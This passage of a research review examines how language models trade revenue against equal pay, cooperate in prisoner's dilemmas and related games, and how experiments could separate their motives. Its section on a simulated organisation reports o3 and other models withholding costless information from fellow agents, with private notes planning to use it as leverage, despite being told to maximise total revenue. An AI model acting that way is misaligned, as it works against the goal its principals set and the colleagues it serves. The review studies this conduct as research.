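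Suppose the tasks in one round have sizes of 100, 60, 30 and 10. If the manager gives the largest to the most productive worker, the next largest to the next most productive, and so on, revenue is 2,900. In the reverse order, it is 1,100. To equalise pay over many rounds, the manager has to give large tasks to unproductive workers about as often as to productive ones. Over the whole game, this costs about 30 per cent of the highest possible revenue.

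The workers' pay adds up to 200 in either order, so the game is constant-sum for them, and "efficiency" refers to the company's revenue. A model that chooses equal pay may dislike gaps between workers, or it may care more about workers than about the company's owner, and the test cannot distinguish these motives. The test can measure how much revenue a model gives up for equal pay when the model is asked for both.

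Each run gets a main score from 0, for the outcome with the most equal pay, to 1, for the outcome with the most revenue. The competency score measures how well the models did in separate runs where they pursued only equal pay or only revenue. Reliability is 1 minus the standard deviation of the main score across runs.

| Model | Score | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
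| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| o4-mini | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
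| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Fifteen of the 16 models leaned towards equal pay, and only Gemini 3 Pro Preview leaned towards revenue. This is much stronger evidence than the composed allocations above, because the competency scores show that nearly all the models could have pursued either goal.

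Competency also matters because a manager that assigned tasks at random could score about the same as one that aimed for equal pay. Perfectly equal pay yields revenue of 1,800 × (1 + 7 + 13 + 19) = 72,000, and the maximum is roughly 103,000. All four workers together earn only 7,200, so differences in pay are small beside differences in revenue. If the score uses these raw amounts, as the published formula implies, it depends almost entirely on revenue. Random assignment would also earn about 72,000 on average and would usually score close to 0, as equal pay does. Fish and colleagues found that competent models also tended to come close to the best available combinations of revenue and equal pay, which makes random assignment an unlikely explanation for most of the table.

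Claude 4.1 Opus's average score of 0.19 can mislead, because each of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. It seems to have settled on one goal or the other in each run, so a single weight on equality doesn't describe its behavior.

Fish and colleagues advise using the scores to rank models, not as absolute measures of preference. They also report that developers whose models leaned more towards equality had models that readers rated as more favourable to the US Democratic Party. The comparison covers only four developers, so it is weak evidence that the scores predict anything outside the game. Their check on wording changed only the user's name and was done on a different test, about patience. The equality scores need their own check for sensitivity to the prompt, because prompt layout greatly altered cooperation in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

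#### Tasks for other models

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their benchmark, a model assigns mathematics and general-knowledge questions to 12 smaller language models over about 100 rounds. Receiving a question counts as a benefit, like an offer of work. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each recipient got, so 1 means they all got the same number. Efficiency is the return on investment, calculated as correct answers divided by the cost of the text the recipients produced. The overall score is fairness times efficiency.

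All 20 models scored between 0.415 and 0.637 on fairness, and Shi and colleagues conclude that most have a strong utilitarian orientation. The simple rules they ran for comparison complicate this conclusion.

| Allocator | Fairness | Return | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: highest return so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (ranked 1st) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
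| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest return of the 20) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5 High (ranked 20th) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Random assignment scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. No model reached 60 per cent of the return that the simple efficiency rule achieved. Grok 4 did worse than the fairness rule on both measures, so a consistent trade-off between them cannot explain its results.

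Much of the inequality therefore added little efficiency. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the ratings of each recipient's general ability that the allocator sees at the start. Several of the models that rank highest in ordinary conversation kept relying on these ratings over the results. A model that keeps choosing a recipient with a good reputation and mediocre results produces inequality without effectively pursuing the largest total. The benchmark did not include runs in which the model had to pursue only one goal, so its scores cannot separate preference from skill.

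In one further experiment, limiting the models to short explanations lowered fairness and raised returns. DeepSeek-V3's fairness, for example, fell from 0.59 to 0.45. In people, by contrast, more time to think was associated with seeking joint gain. In another experiment, promising the models rewards for equal distributions, or threatening penalties for unequal ones, raised fairness by 0.08 on average and reduced returns.

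### Why the studies disagree

Model generation is the easiest explanation to test, because Fish and colleagues and Shi and colleagues ran several of the same models.

| Model | Workers and revenue (0 = equal pay) | Tasks for other models: fairness | Tasks for other models: return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.483 | 61.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 0.438 | 61.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.06 | 0.490 | 68.93 |
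| o4-mini | 0.07 | 0.445 | 61.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.19 | 0.525 | 48.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.444 | 46.79 |

GPT-4.1 equalised the workers' pay almost perfectly, yet it distributed tasks among other models far less equally than random assignment does. The other models show the same conflict, so a change between generations cannot explain it. The newer models also show no common trend. OpenAI's models moved towards revenue, from between 0.00 and 0.07 before GPT-5 to 0.23 with GPT-5, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus was closer to equal pay than any earlier Claude model in the test.

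The model was an outside allocator in both of these studies, so role does not explain the conflict between them either. Role does affect results within studies. Llama 3.3's offers fell by 72 points when it advised a person instead of playing for itself. Hosseini and Khanna gave models two problems with the same structure, one as an outsider and one as a recipient. The models' allocations differed between the two roles, while people's did not. In further runs, some models favoured themselves and others sacrificed their own share. The effect of role therefore has no consistent direction, but it is a good reason not to pool results from the two groups above.

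That leaves the task. GPT-4o is the clearest case, because it almost never composed an equal allocation, usually chose one from a menu, and kept workers' pay nearly equal. At least four features of the tasks could produce such differences:

- **The stated goal.** Fish and colleagues told models to minimise differences in pay, and Hosseini and Khanna asked for the fairest allocation. Without a request for fairness, the models in the second study mostly maximised the total.
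- **The difficulty of finding equality.** A manager can equalise pay by giving the largest task to whoever has earned least. Equalising the value of several goods requires a search.
- **The cost of equality.** Equal pay cost about 30 per cent of revenue. In the benchmark with 12 recipients, moving from the efficiency rule to the fairness rule cut the return by 68 per cent. A model with one fixed weight on equality could accept the first cost and refuse the second.
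- **The recipients.** Fish and colleagues described workers who earn pay. Shi and colleagues used other language models, whose benefit from an extra task is hard to take seriously.

Experiments that held the model constant directly support the first two. The other two are inferences from comparing the designs, and nobody has varied either one on its own.

Some differences between models persist across tasks. In the menu experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose equality, while Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the largest total. In the other task, Gemini models had the three highest scores for favoring revenue over equal pay, though Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception and Gemini 1.5 Pro's low competency makes its score hard to interpret. Still, the agreement between two quite different tasks suggests that models have tendencies of their own, which the task can strengthen or hide.

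Researchers could separate several of these explanations with the three-good problem above. They would have the same model either compose an allocation or choose among the four in the table, using a prompt that either asks for the fairest one or states no goal. In further runs, they would tell the model to make the payoffs equal. If it then chooses (35, 35) from the table but cannot compose it, the difference between the two tasks comes from having to search for the allocation. If it can compose (35, 35) when told to equalize payoffs, but otherwise does so only when the prompt mentions fairness, the request for fairness is producing the equality. Repeating the test with (50, 50) in place of (35, 35) would show how much the results depend on the joint payoff lost by dividing equally.

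## Testing the motives in games with another player

In decomposed games, the partner only receives a payoff. Deployed agents often face a partner who also acts, and they may treat that partner differently. Strategic games can test for this if the experimenter controls what the agent knows about the partner's move.

### Disclosing the partner's move

The simplest control is to tell the agent what its partner has already chosen, so that its expectations about that choice don't affect its own. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8, 6, 2 and 0, the agent chooses between (6, 6) and (8, 0) if the partner has cooperated, and between (0, 8) and (2, 2) if the partner has defected. The prompt should also state that the game has only one round.

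Joint-gain seekers and agents that care only about their partner both cooperate whatever the partner does, while equality seekers and reciprocators both copy the partner. Changing the payoffs distinguishes the two types of agent in each pair.

Raising the highest payoff from 8 to 14 identifies joint-gain seekers. If the partner has cooperated, defecting now gives the larger total, 14 instead of 12. If the partner has defected, cooperating gives a total of 14 and defecting gives 4. A joint-gain seeker therefore does the opposite of its partner, and none of the other motives in the table below leads to this pattern. Eek and Gärling used the same idea to test students with a modified dilemma.

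Giving one player a head start can distinguish an agent that seeks equality from one that reciprocates. In this example, the payoffs are again 8, 6, 2 and 0, and the partner starts with 8 extra points. If the partner cooperates, the agent can cooperate and finish with 6 points to the partner's 14, or defect so that both finish with 8. An equality seeker therefore defects. If the agent has the head start instead and the partner defects, the agent can cooperate so that both finish with 8, or defect and finish with 10 points to the partner's 2. An equality seeker therefore cooperates. A reciprocator copies the partner, so it cooperates in the first case and defects in the second.

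In the table, the first letter is the response to a cooperator and the second is the response to a defector (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| Motive | 8-6-2-0 | 14-6-2-0 | 8-6-2-0, partner starts 8 ahead | 8-6-2-0, agent starts 8 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gain | CC | DC | CC | CC |
| Equality | CD | CD | DD | CC |
| Own payoff | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| Other's payoff | CC | CC | CC | CC |
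| Lowest-payoff rule | CD | CD | DD | CC |
| Relative advantage | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| Reciprocity | CD | CD | CD | CD |

Equality still looks the same as the lowest-payoff rule, and own payoff still looks the same as relative advantage. The three decomposed items described earlier separate both pairs. The head start also works only if the agent counts the extra points toward the payoffs, so the prompt should state that they count.

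Another way to separate equality from reciprocity is to choose the partner's move at random and tell the agent so. The partner has then been neither kind nor unkind, so a reciprocator has no reason to reward or punish the partner, but an equality seeker still copies the move.

#### How close to pure joint gain?

An agent that cares mostly about itself can also show the DC pattern in the 14-6-2-0 game. With w = 0.2 and g = 0, for example, it defects on a cooperator to get the 14 points, and cooperates with a defector because giving up 2 points gives the partner 12 more. Comparing the agent's choices across several games narrows down the possible motives.

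| Game | Cooperates with a cooperator if w + g is above | Cooperates with a defector if w − g is above |
|---|---|---|
| 8-6-2-0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 14-6-2-0 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 11-6-5-0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 13-6-5-0 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The agent with w = 0.2 defects throughout the 8-6-2-0 game, which distinguishes it from a joint-gain seeker. The last two games are a stricter test, because an agent that always cooperates in 11-6-5-0 but defects against a cooperator in 13-6-5-0 must have w between about 0.45 and 0.54 and g below about 0.04.

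Researchers should also present the same pairs of payoffs as decomposed games. If a model chooses (6, 6) over (8, 0) when the other person is passive but not when a partner has cooperated, the difference comes from the presence of another player, because the payoffs are identical.

### When players can take turns

The altered dilemma separates the motives in single rounds, but when it is repeated, both motives can favor the same strategy. In the 14-6-2-0 game, two players can take turns defecting, so that each alternates between earning 14 and 0 and averages 7 a round, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. Taking turns gives the largest joint gain and leaves the players with equal totals after an even number of rounds.

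Suppose the experimenter tells the agent that its partner will cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2.

| Agent's two moves | Total payoffs | Joint gain | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, cooperate | (14, 14) | 28 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | (8, 8) | 16 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | (16, 2) | 18 | 14 |
| Cooperate, cooperate | (6, 20) | 26 | 14 |

An equality seeker that considers each round separately copies the partner and ends with (8, 8). One that considers total payoffs across rounds and has any preference for higher payoffs takes turns and ends with (14, 14), just like a joint-gain seeker, so doing the opposite of the partner is no longer evidence of joint-gain seeking.

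To score repeated games, researchers should work out which move best serves each motive in every round, given the payoffs so far, and count only the rounds in which those moves differ. An extra last round can separate the two motives. Suppose both players have 14 points going into round 3. If the partner cooperates, the agent can end with (20, 20) by cooperating or (28, 14) by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent can end with (14, 28) by cooperating or (16, 16) by defecting. A joint-gain seeker defects in the first case and cooperates in the second, while an equality seeker again copies the partner. The agent should learn the partner's last move only when that round begins, so that it cannot plan for that move in earlier rounds.

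A scripted partner is important here because two agents that both seek joint gain may defect at the same time while trying to take turns. Their low total would then reflect poor coordination.

### The same models in one-shot choices and in games

Weights measured with a passive recipient may not predict how a model plays with a partner. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tested this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), using the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They estimated each model's weights from 15 sets of one-shot choices and, separately, from each of three games.

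The one-shot tasks included the SVO slider's primary items, Kerschbamer's ladders and budget lines with changing prices. Other tasks offered a choice between money and a benefit to the environment. The games also had an environmental outcome, which appeared in the prompt separately from the players' earnings.

In each game, the model and a scripted partner received ten tokens per round for one to five rounds, and each chose a number from 0 to 10. The prompt stated the partner's rule, such as always giving the same amount, copying the model's previous move or punishing a low contribution for one round.

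- In the public goods game, each token contributed returned between 0.525 and 0.975 tokens to the model and a separately set amount in the same range to the partner. Contributing always cost the model something in the current round, but raised the total unless the scenario converted the two players' earnings at very different rates.
- In the collective-risk game, the players could lose some or all of the tokens they had kept if their contributions missed a target.
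- In the common-pool game, the players drew on a shared stock, and each unit of effort earned less as their combined effort rose.

A selfish model can look cooperative in the collective-risk game. Suppose the target is 10, the partner gives 5 and missing the target carries a 90 per cent risk of losing everything. A model that gives 5 keeps 5 for certain, while one that gives nothing keeps 1 on average, so a selfish model contributes. If the risk is 10 per cent and the loss is a quarter of the tokens, giving nothing leaves 9.75 on average, so a selfish model keeps its tokens.

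Abels and colleagues ran 500 scenarios per game, 100 of them ten times. They fitted the Preference-Behavior Model, a random-utility model with extra terms for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating moves and occasional random choices. Without the environmental term, its value formula is equivalent to the one used here, where w is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner and g is the equality weight divided by the money weight.

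#### Without a persona

When the prompt gave no persona, all three models weighted their own and the other's payoff about equally in the one-shot choices and gave almost no weight to equality, which looks like joint-gain seeking. In all three games, they still gave almost no weight to equality, but they also gave almost none to their partner's payoff, so they looked almost selfish. They also gave the environment less weight in the games than in the one-shot choices.

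The difference appeared in the models' behaviour as well as in the estimates. Abels and colleagues used the one-shot weights to predict choices in the last round of each game, when no future rounds remained to plan for. Every model earned more for itself than predicted in every game. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept much more for themselves and left their partners with little.

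The one-shot result is evidence against a strong concern for equality, but it does not show that g was zero. The models gave the environment a high weight in those tasks, which left less weight for money. If a model's money weight were 0.2 and its equality weight 0.02, g would be 0.1. With w = 1/2, that model would give up 0.2 units of joint gain to reduce the gap by one unit.

Several differences between the tasks could explain the shift towards self-interest. A partner that follows a published rule may look like a computer program, and a model has little reason to value a program's earnings. The games also present formulas and numbers, which may suggest that the task is to maximise earnings. Abels and colleagues specify low reasoning effort for the one-shot tasks but no setting for the games, so the amount of reasoning could also have differed. Disclosed-partner items with the same payoffs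 as decomposed games would remove most of these differences. As with language models, people's choices in one game can be a poor guide to their choices in another.

#### With a persona

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 personas, 23 of which had definite target weights. One called for the best outcome for both people together, regardless of equality, and another called for the smallest difference in payoffs, even if one or both people got less. These personas are close to the positive controls described earlier. The table compares some target weights with the average estimates.

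| Weight | Target | Estimate in games | Estimate in one-shot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Equality (wants a larger gap) | −0.5 | −0.270 | −0.338 |
| Equality (wants a larger gap) | −1 | −0.988 | −0.967 |
| Partner's share of the money weight | 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Partner's share of the money weight | 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Money | 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |

The models could pursue equality or their partner's payoff when told to, so inability does not explain why they played almost selfishly without a persona. They matched intermediate targets less precisely. For example, target money weights of one third and one half produced average estimates of 0.471 and 0.484 in the games. A purely environmental persona had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk game but only 0.423 in the common-pool game.

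Abels and colleagues also used the weights and behavioural terms fitted to one game to predict choices in another. In most comparisons, these predictions were as good as or better than those of a perfect planner with the persona's target weights. Estimates from the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for the other two games.

These transfer results average over the 23 personas, which differ far more from each other than ordinary prompts do. They show that the effects of strong instructions carry over between games, but they are weaker evidence that a model's default weights carry over. Each persona and game also had only one wording, so nobody knows how much rephrasing the prompts would change the estimates.

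### SVO instructions in the centipede game

Another way to connect one-shot choices with games is to tell a model which choices it has supposedly made and see whether it plays accordingly. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* gave eight models the SVO profiles of people who had played the centipede game. Each profile listed a person's six slider choices, the resulting angle and a label for the person's type.

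In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to pass or to take 75 per cent of a pot and leave the rest to the other player. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. If both keep passing, Player B makes the sixth and last decision. If Player B passes too, both players get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in the other.

| Player B's last choice | B's payoff, A's payoff | Joint gain | Payoff gap |
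|---|---|---|---|
| Take | (180, 60) | 240 | 120 |
| Pass, zero ending | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Pass, fair ending | (140, 140) | 280 | 0 |

With the zero ending, this last choice is a separating item, but an extreme one, since an agent would pass only if w + g exceeded 1.5. With the fair ending, passing increases both joint gain and equality, and an agent passes if w + g exceeds 1/3. Earlier decisions also depend on what the player expects the other player to do.

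The models responded to the profiles. The published regression, which pools all eight models, can be used to compare a selfish profile (0 degrees) with one at 37 degrees, which fits either joint-gain seeking or equality seeking. With the fair ending, the estimated chance of taking at the last decision falls from 59 per cent for the selfish profile to 33 per cent for the other. With the zero ending, it rises slightly, from 90 to 93 per cent. The models therefore avoided an outcome that would have left both players with nothing, rather than simply passing more often when the profile was more prosocial.

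The profiles also made the models play more like the people, reducing the average error by 36 per cent with the fair ending and 25 per cent with the zero ending. But the models often remained far from the human data. With the zero ending, a player who randomly took half the time would have matched people more closely than six of the eight models did.

The comprehension test makes some of the better matches hard to interpret. Most models answered the whole test correctly more than 97 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B did so less than 23 per cent of the time. With the fair ending, GPT-5.4 Mini nevertheless matched people most closely. A model that cannot reliably state the payoffs may be associating the word "prosocial" with passing, without evaluating the outcomes.

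The label checks were more reassuring, because models without SVO profiles played similarly when the researchers swapped the players' names or the letters for taking and passing. But the models' own slider scores did not predict how they played. Like the results from the three open-weight models above, this suggests that researchers should not infer behaviour in a game from an SVO angle.

For two of OpenAI's models, the last choice reveals something about their motives without any profile. GPT-5.4 always took from the third decision onwards, so with the fair ending it preferred (180, 60) to (140, 140). This implies that w + g was below 1/3 and rules out pure joint-gain seeking. GPT-5.1 always passed with the fair ending, as both joint-gain seekers and equality seekers would at the last decision.

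### When equal actions also raise the total

Either aim can lead to equal shares, so a model's mention of fairness does not show which one it was pursuing. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play two economic games and concluded that fairness is central to the agents' reasoning.

In the resource-sharing game, players bid for shares of a fixed resource and pay what they bid. Two identical players get a payoff of 0.5 each if they both bid 0.5, and 0.9 each if they both bid 0.1, because they divide the same resource but pay less. The lower bids raise the joint gain and keep the payoffs equal. The prompt for the cooperative version described this advantage and instructed the agent to aim for low bids, match a cooperative opponent, and punish one that exploited it. The agents' success shows that they could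 follow this strategy, but not that they would have chosen it without the prompt.

A small change to the Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce, could separate the motives. In the two-player version, each player earns its own output times (15 minus total output). Players who consider only their own payoff settle on 5 units each. Yao and colleagues found that the agents moved to 3.75 each, which raises the combined payoff from 50 to 56.25. Any division of those 7.5 units would give the same combined payoff, so seeking joint gain explains why the agents reduced output but not why they divided it equally.

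Disclosing that the partner will produce 2.5 units would separate the aims.

| Agent produces | Payoffs | Joint gain | Payoff gap | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | (25, 25) | 50 | 0 | Equality |
| 5 | (37.5, 18.75) | 56.25 | 18.75 | Joint gain |
| 6.25 | (39.1, 15.6) | 54.7 | 23.4 | Own payoff |

Yao and colleagues describe the agents with a formula that gives weight to the other player's payoff and penalizes differences between the players' actions. They call the penalty inequity aversion, but equal actions lead to equal payoffs only when the players are identical. If one player values each unit at 15 and the other at 13, and both produce 3.5 units, they earn 28 and 21.

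One action is also not enough to estimate both the weight on the partner's payoff and the penalty. In the second round, an agent reduced its output to 4 while its partner stayed at 5. Yao and colleagues interpret this as a weight of 0.4 and no penalty, but a weight of 0.6 and a penalty of 1 fit the same action exactly.

In the last round, an agent played the selfish best response. This suggests that at least some of the earlier cooperation was a way to earn more over the ten rounds. The agents also mentioned in their written reasoning how few rounds were left.

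#### Partners who always earn the same

A task also can't show whether players care about equality if their payoffs are equal whatever they do. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared 800 agents, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 764 people. Each player chose one of nine numbered locations, where a higher number meant a larger reward but a greater risk of attack by a predator. Pairs went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the outcome equally.

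The payoff gap was therefore always zero, and each player received half the total. Such a task cannot separate self-interest, joint-gain seeking and equality seeking. Okada and colleagues estimated a "social weight" of 0.21 for the agents and 0.34 for people. This weight may reflect how far a player took account of the partner's different attitude to risk, but it does not measure w.

The study is more useful for understanding reciprocity. Both agents and people moved towards their partners' preferred level of risk. People moved further when they were far from their partner, and they adjusted when the partner had just moved towards them. The agents responded only weakly to their distance from their partners, and Okada and colleagues found no statistically detectable response to the partner's latest move. Average behaviour can therefore look reciprocal even when players are not responding to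 each other's moves.

All the agents used the same model, and most pairs combined personas with different attitudes to risk, so the result may not apply to other models or prompts. Researchers could use the same task to study equality by giving one partner a larger share of the reward at some locations.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Models can fail to raise the joint gain even when they would lose nothing by doing so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simulated organisation for 20 rounds. Each agent had tasks that required four pieces of information, many of which other agents held. Agents could request and send information without penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The researchers prompted the agents to maximise the organisation's total revenue.

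Agents following a simple rule, to ask for everything they needed and send everything requested, completed 204 tasks. The table gives each model's results as a percentage of that number. In the second column, software made all the requests and the model decided whether to answer them. In the third, software answered every request and the model did the rest.

| Model | Model does everything | Requests automated | Answers automated |
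|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 completed nearly all the tasks when software answered requests, so it clearly could ask for information and finish tasks. But it completed very few when the agents had to answer the requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

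The evidence is strongest for o3. About 39 per cent of its private notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece of information, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. The evidence is less clear for o3-mini, which sent about 95 pieces of information for every 100 requests when it did everything itself, yet completed far fewer tasks once software made the requests. The automated requests may have changed how it worked, so the low number of completed tasks does not directly measure its willingness to help.

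Sending information never lowered the sender's revenue, so immediate self-interest does not explain why agents withheld it. An agent seeking joint gain would have had reason to send it. The agents may have hoped to trade information for something they needed later, which would be self-interest based on a poor understanding of the task. They may also have wanted to do better than the others. Hiding the other agents' revenue raised output by 49 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 22 per cent for o3, which fits a competitive motive. But the same change also removed the agents' earlier private notes and public system messages, so the cause is uncertain.

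Researchers could also use this environment to test for equality seeking. Under the formula, sending information that raises another agent's revenue by one unit is worth w + g to the sender if the recipient is behind and w − g if the recipient is ahead. A joint-gain seeker helps either recipient, while an agent with g above w helps only those who are behind. Because the agents could see each other's revenue, researchers could check the existing records for this pattern.

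### What cooperation rates show

A cooperation rate can show that two models behave differently. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Over several generations of Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Upgrading a model within either family could therefore greatly change how an agent acts, even with the same prompt.

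High cooperation rates in this comparison do not show whether an agent is motivated by joint gain or equality, even over a whole match. The prisoner's dilemma used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two players who took turns defecting would each average 2.5 a round, while two who always cooperated would each earn 3. An agent with either motive would therefore cooperate steadily with a cooperating partner.

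Very low cooperation rates are more informative. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, whatever its opponent did. An agent seeking either joint gain or equality would have cooperated with an opponent that always cooperated, so this behaviour counts against both motives.

The comparison also included opponents that always defected. With these payoffs, an agent that expects defection cooperates only if w − g is above 0.2. Continued cooperation with such an opponent would therefore be evidence for joint gain or concern for the other player as the motive, and against equality or reciprocity. Affonso has published the data, so other researchers could make this comparison without rerunning the games.

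Cooperation rates also predicted little about bargaining. Affonso found that models with high rates did not demand less when two players had to divide a sum. A developer who needs to know how an agent will split a budget should therefore test that decision directly.

The evidence about reasoning models has the same limitation. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Piedrahita and co-authors in which reasoning models contributed less in public goods games. In Affonso's data the gap was small, with Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperating in 28.5 per cent of cases and its reasoning version in 26.5 per cent. Even where reasoning lowers contributions, the rate alone does not show whether reasoning has reduced concern for the total or for equality.

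The 14-6-2-0 game with a disclosed partner could show which concern has changed. An agent with w = 0.5 and g = 0.2 cooperates with both cooperators and defectors. If reasoning reduced g to zero, the agent would start defecting on cooperators but keep cooperating with defectors. If reasoning instead reduced w to 0.2, the agent would defect on both.
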